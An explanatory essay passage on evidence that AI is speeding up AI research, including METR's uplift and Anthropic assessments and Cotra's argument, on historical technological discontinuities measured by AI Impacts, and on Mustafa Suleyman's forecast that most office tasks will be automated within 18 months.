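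Epoch's result is consistent with Anthropic's index, because AI can do a quarter of the tasks in a research programme under supervision and still fail when it has to choose and run the whole project.

### Is AI research speeding up?

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how much a better model helps when a person stays in charge. Researchers tried to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with a single task, and the task's goal was unusually easy to measure.

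METR also sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks to assess whether the company's progress had accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the remaining figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it.

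Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to more than double their pace to double the total. If each source used to supply half of the progress, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast.
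2. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which might raise the figure to about ten.

Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But the result depends heavily on the relative weights given to labour and experiments. If labour counted for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, tripling progress would take about five times the labour instead of nine. A tenfold speed-up would also mean that AI saves researchers nine-tenths of their time on all their work, which is hard to reconcile with an index showing that Claude led only a quarter of the work two months earlier. METR's estimate that progress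 has roughly doubled is better supported than any estimate of how fast individual researchers are working.

A doubling matters most if it leads to further doublings. Suppose each equal step in capability takes a fraction *r* of the time of the step before it, and the first takes 12 months. Then

total time for all later steps and the first = 12 / (1 − r) months, if r is below 1

If *r* is one-half, any number of steps fits into 24 months, until something outside the model, such as the supply of chips, slows progress. If *r* is 1, each step takes a year and progress doesn't accelerate. Help from better AI lowers *r*, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas raises it. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but one year of faster progress is too little to estimate *r* with any confidence.

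Observers disagree on whether 2026 has kept pace with *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up in AI R&D several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the real tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted. Both could be right, because benchmark scores can rise quickly while AI still struggles with long, messy work.

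The 2026 evidence makes older trends an unsafe guide to what AI will be able to do in a few years. It gives much less reason to expect courts or hospitals to change faster than they did for earlier technologies.

### Sudden jumps in earlier technologies

Some people doubt fast change in AI because they think technology always improves gradually. The research group AI Impacts looked for exceptions. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the group measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it was worth. If a measure had been growing by a fraction *g* each year, then

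size of jump in years = ln(new level / old level) / ln(1 + g)

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. A jump in a trend is substantial if it is worth at least ten years of earlier progress, and large if it is worth at least a hundred. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. Sixty-three events produced 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Only ten events caused a large jump that was also robust, meaning it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

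*AI Impacts*, a forum post that collects the results, includes the time it took to send a short message across the Atlantic. Ships had been getting faster so slowly that the first telegraph cable, in 1858, cut this time by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. That cable failed within weeks and customers had to wait until 1866 for a lasting service, so a sudden advance in what a technology can do may not give people something they can use right away.

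AI Impacts mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps, so its counts overstate how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and rougher check, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but not rare enough to rule out.

The measure is also less useful for a field that is already moving fast. A tenfold improvement equals about 116 years of progress in a field that improves by 2 percent a year, but less than six years in one that improves by 50 percent a year. AI could change too fast for institutions to cope and still not register a substantial jump on this measure. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects something like this and says its model contains no discontinuities, only growth that becomes very steep.

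### A forecast about office work, taken apart

In a February 2026 video interview with the Financial Times, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said he expected AI to reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". For people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, he said "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months (quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*). Fortune (2026) took this to mean that law and business graduates had 18 months before they were "out of luck", but Suleyman was talking about tasks and did not say that the jobs would disappear. His deadline falls between February and August 2027, so the forecast can still come true.

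**Capability.** The first part of Suleyman's forecast is that AI will be able to do most of these tasks as well as people. Chess is a reason not to dismiss this, because a machine's results improve fastest when it is close to human level. Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have also mostly been too low. But company leaders have tended to predict advances too early. Todd found that shorter forecasts took up to three times as long as promised to come true. If the same happens here, Suleyman's 18 months could become as many as 54, which would move the deadline to August 2030.

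Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Models could plausibly reach that standard on many tasks by August 2027. Doing most professional tasks without anyone checking the work is much harder, as hospitals found with radiology software.

**Adoption.** "Will be fully automated" also implies that firms will have handed the tasks over to AI, and this part of the forecast will almost certainly fail. The history of electric motors suggests that adoption takes far longer than buying the technology, because firms have to reorganise. AI needs no new building, so adoption should take less than forty years, but far more than 18 months. Even if the share of American businesses using AI grew three times as fast as it did over the past year, fewer than half would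 be using it for anything in August 2027. The share would be much higher among large firms, but using AI for something is far from automating most office tasks.

Many readers took Suleyman's quoted words as a prediction of job losses, though he did not make one there. The past cases point to different outcomes for the occupations he named. If marketing becomes cheaper, firms might order much more of it, which could protect marketing jobs as demand for cheaper cloth protected factory weavers' jobs. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, so accountants who mainly prepare them have less protection. Courts can insist on a human lawyer, as chess tournaments insist on human players. Project managers do a lot of the work between tasks that Narayanan expects people to keep doing.

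Jobs can go quickly once an employer is ready to switch, as telephone operators' jobs did, so one large firm could cut a department within weeks. Nationally, though, the numbers of operators, farm horses and bank tellers all fell over decades. AI could well be faster, but if it follows the same pattern as farm horses, the first national sign will be a fall in the hiring of trainees. Total employment in the affected occupations may show little effect by August 2027.

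Suleyman's forecast makes no explicit claim about profits, but a shareholder might reasonably infer that Microsoft's products are about to become very valuable, since the company sells an AI assistant for office work and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The history of the railways is a reason to doubt this, because competition between lines passed much of the benefit to passengers. If several companies can automate the same office work, competition could likewise pass most of the savings to their customers, and Microsoft's shareholders might gain little even if Suleyman is right.
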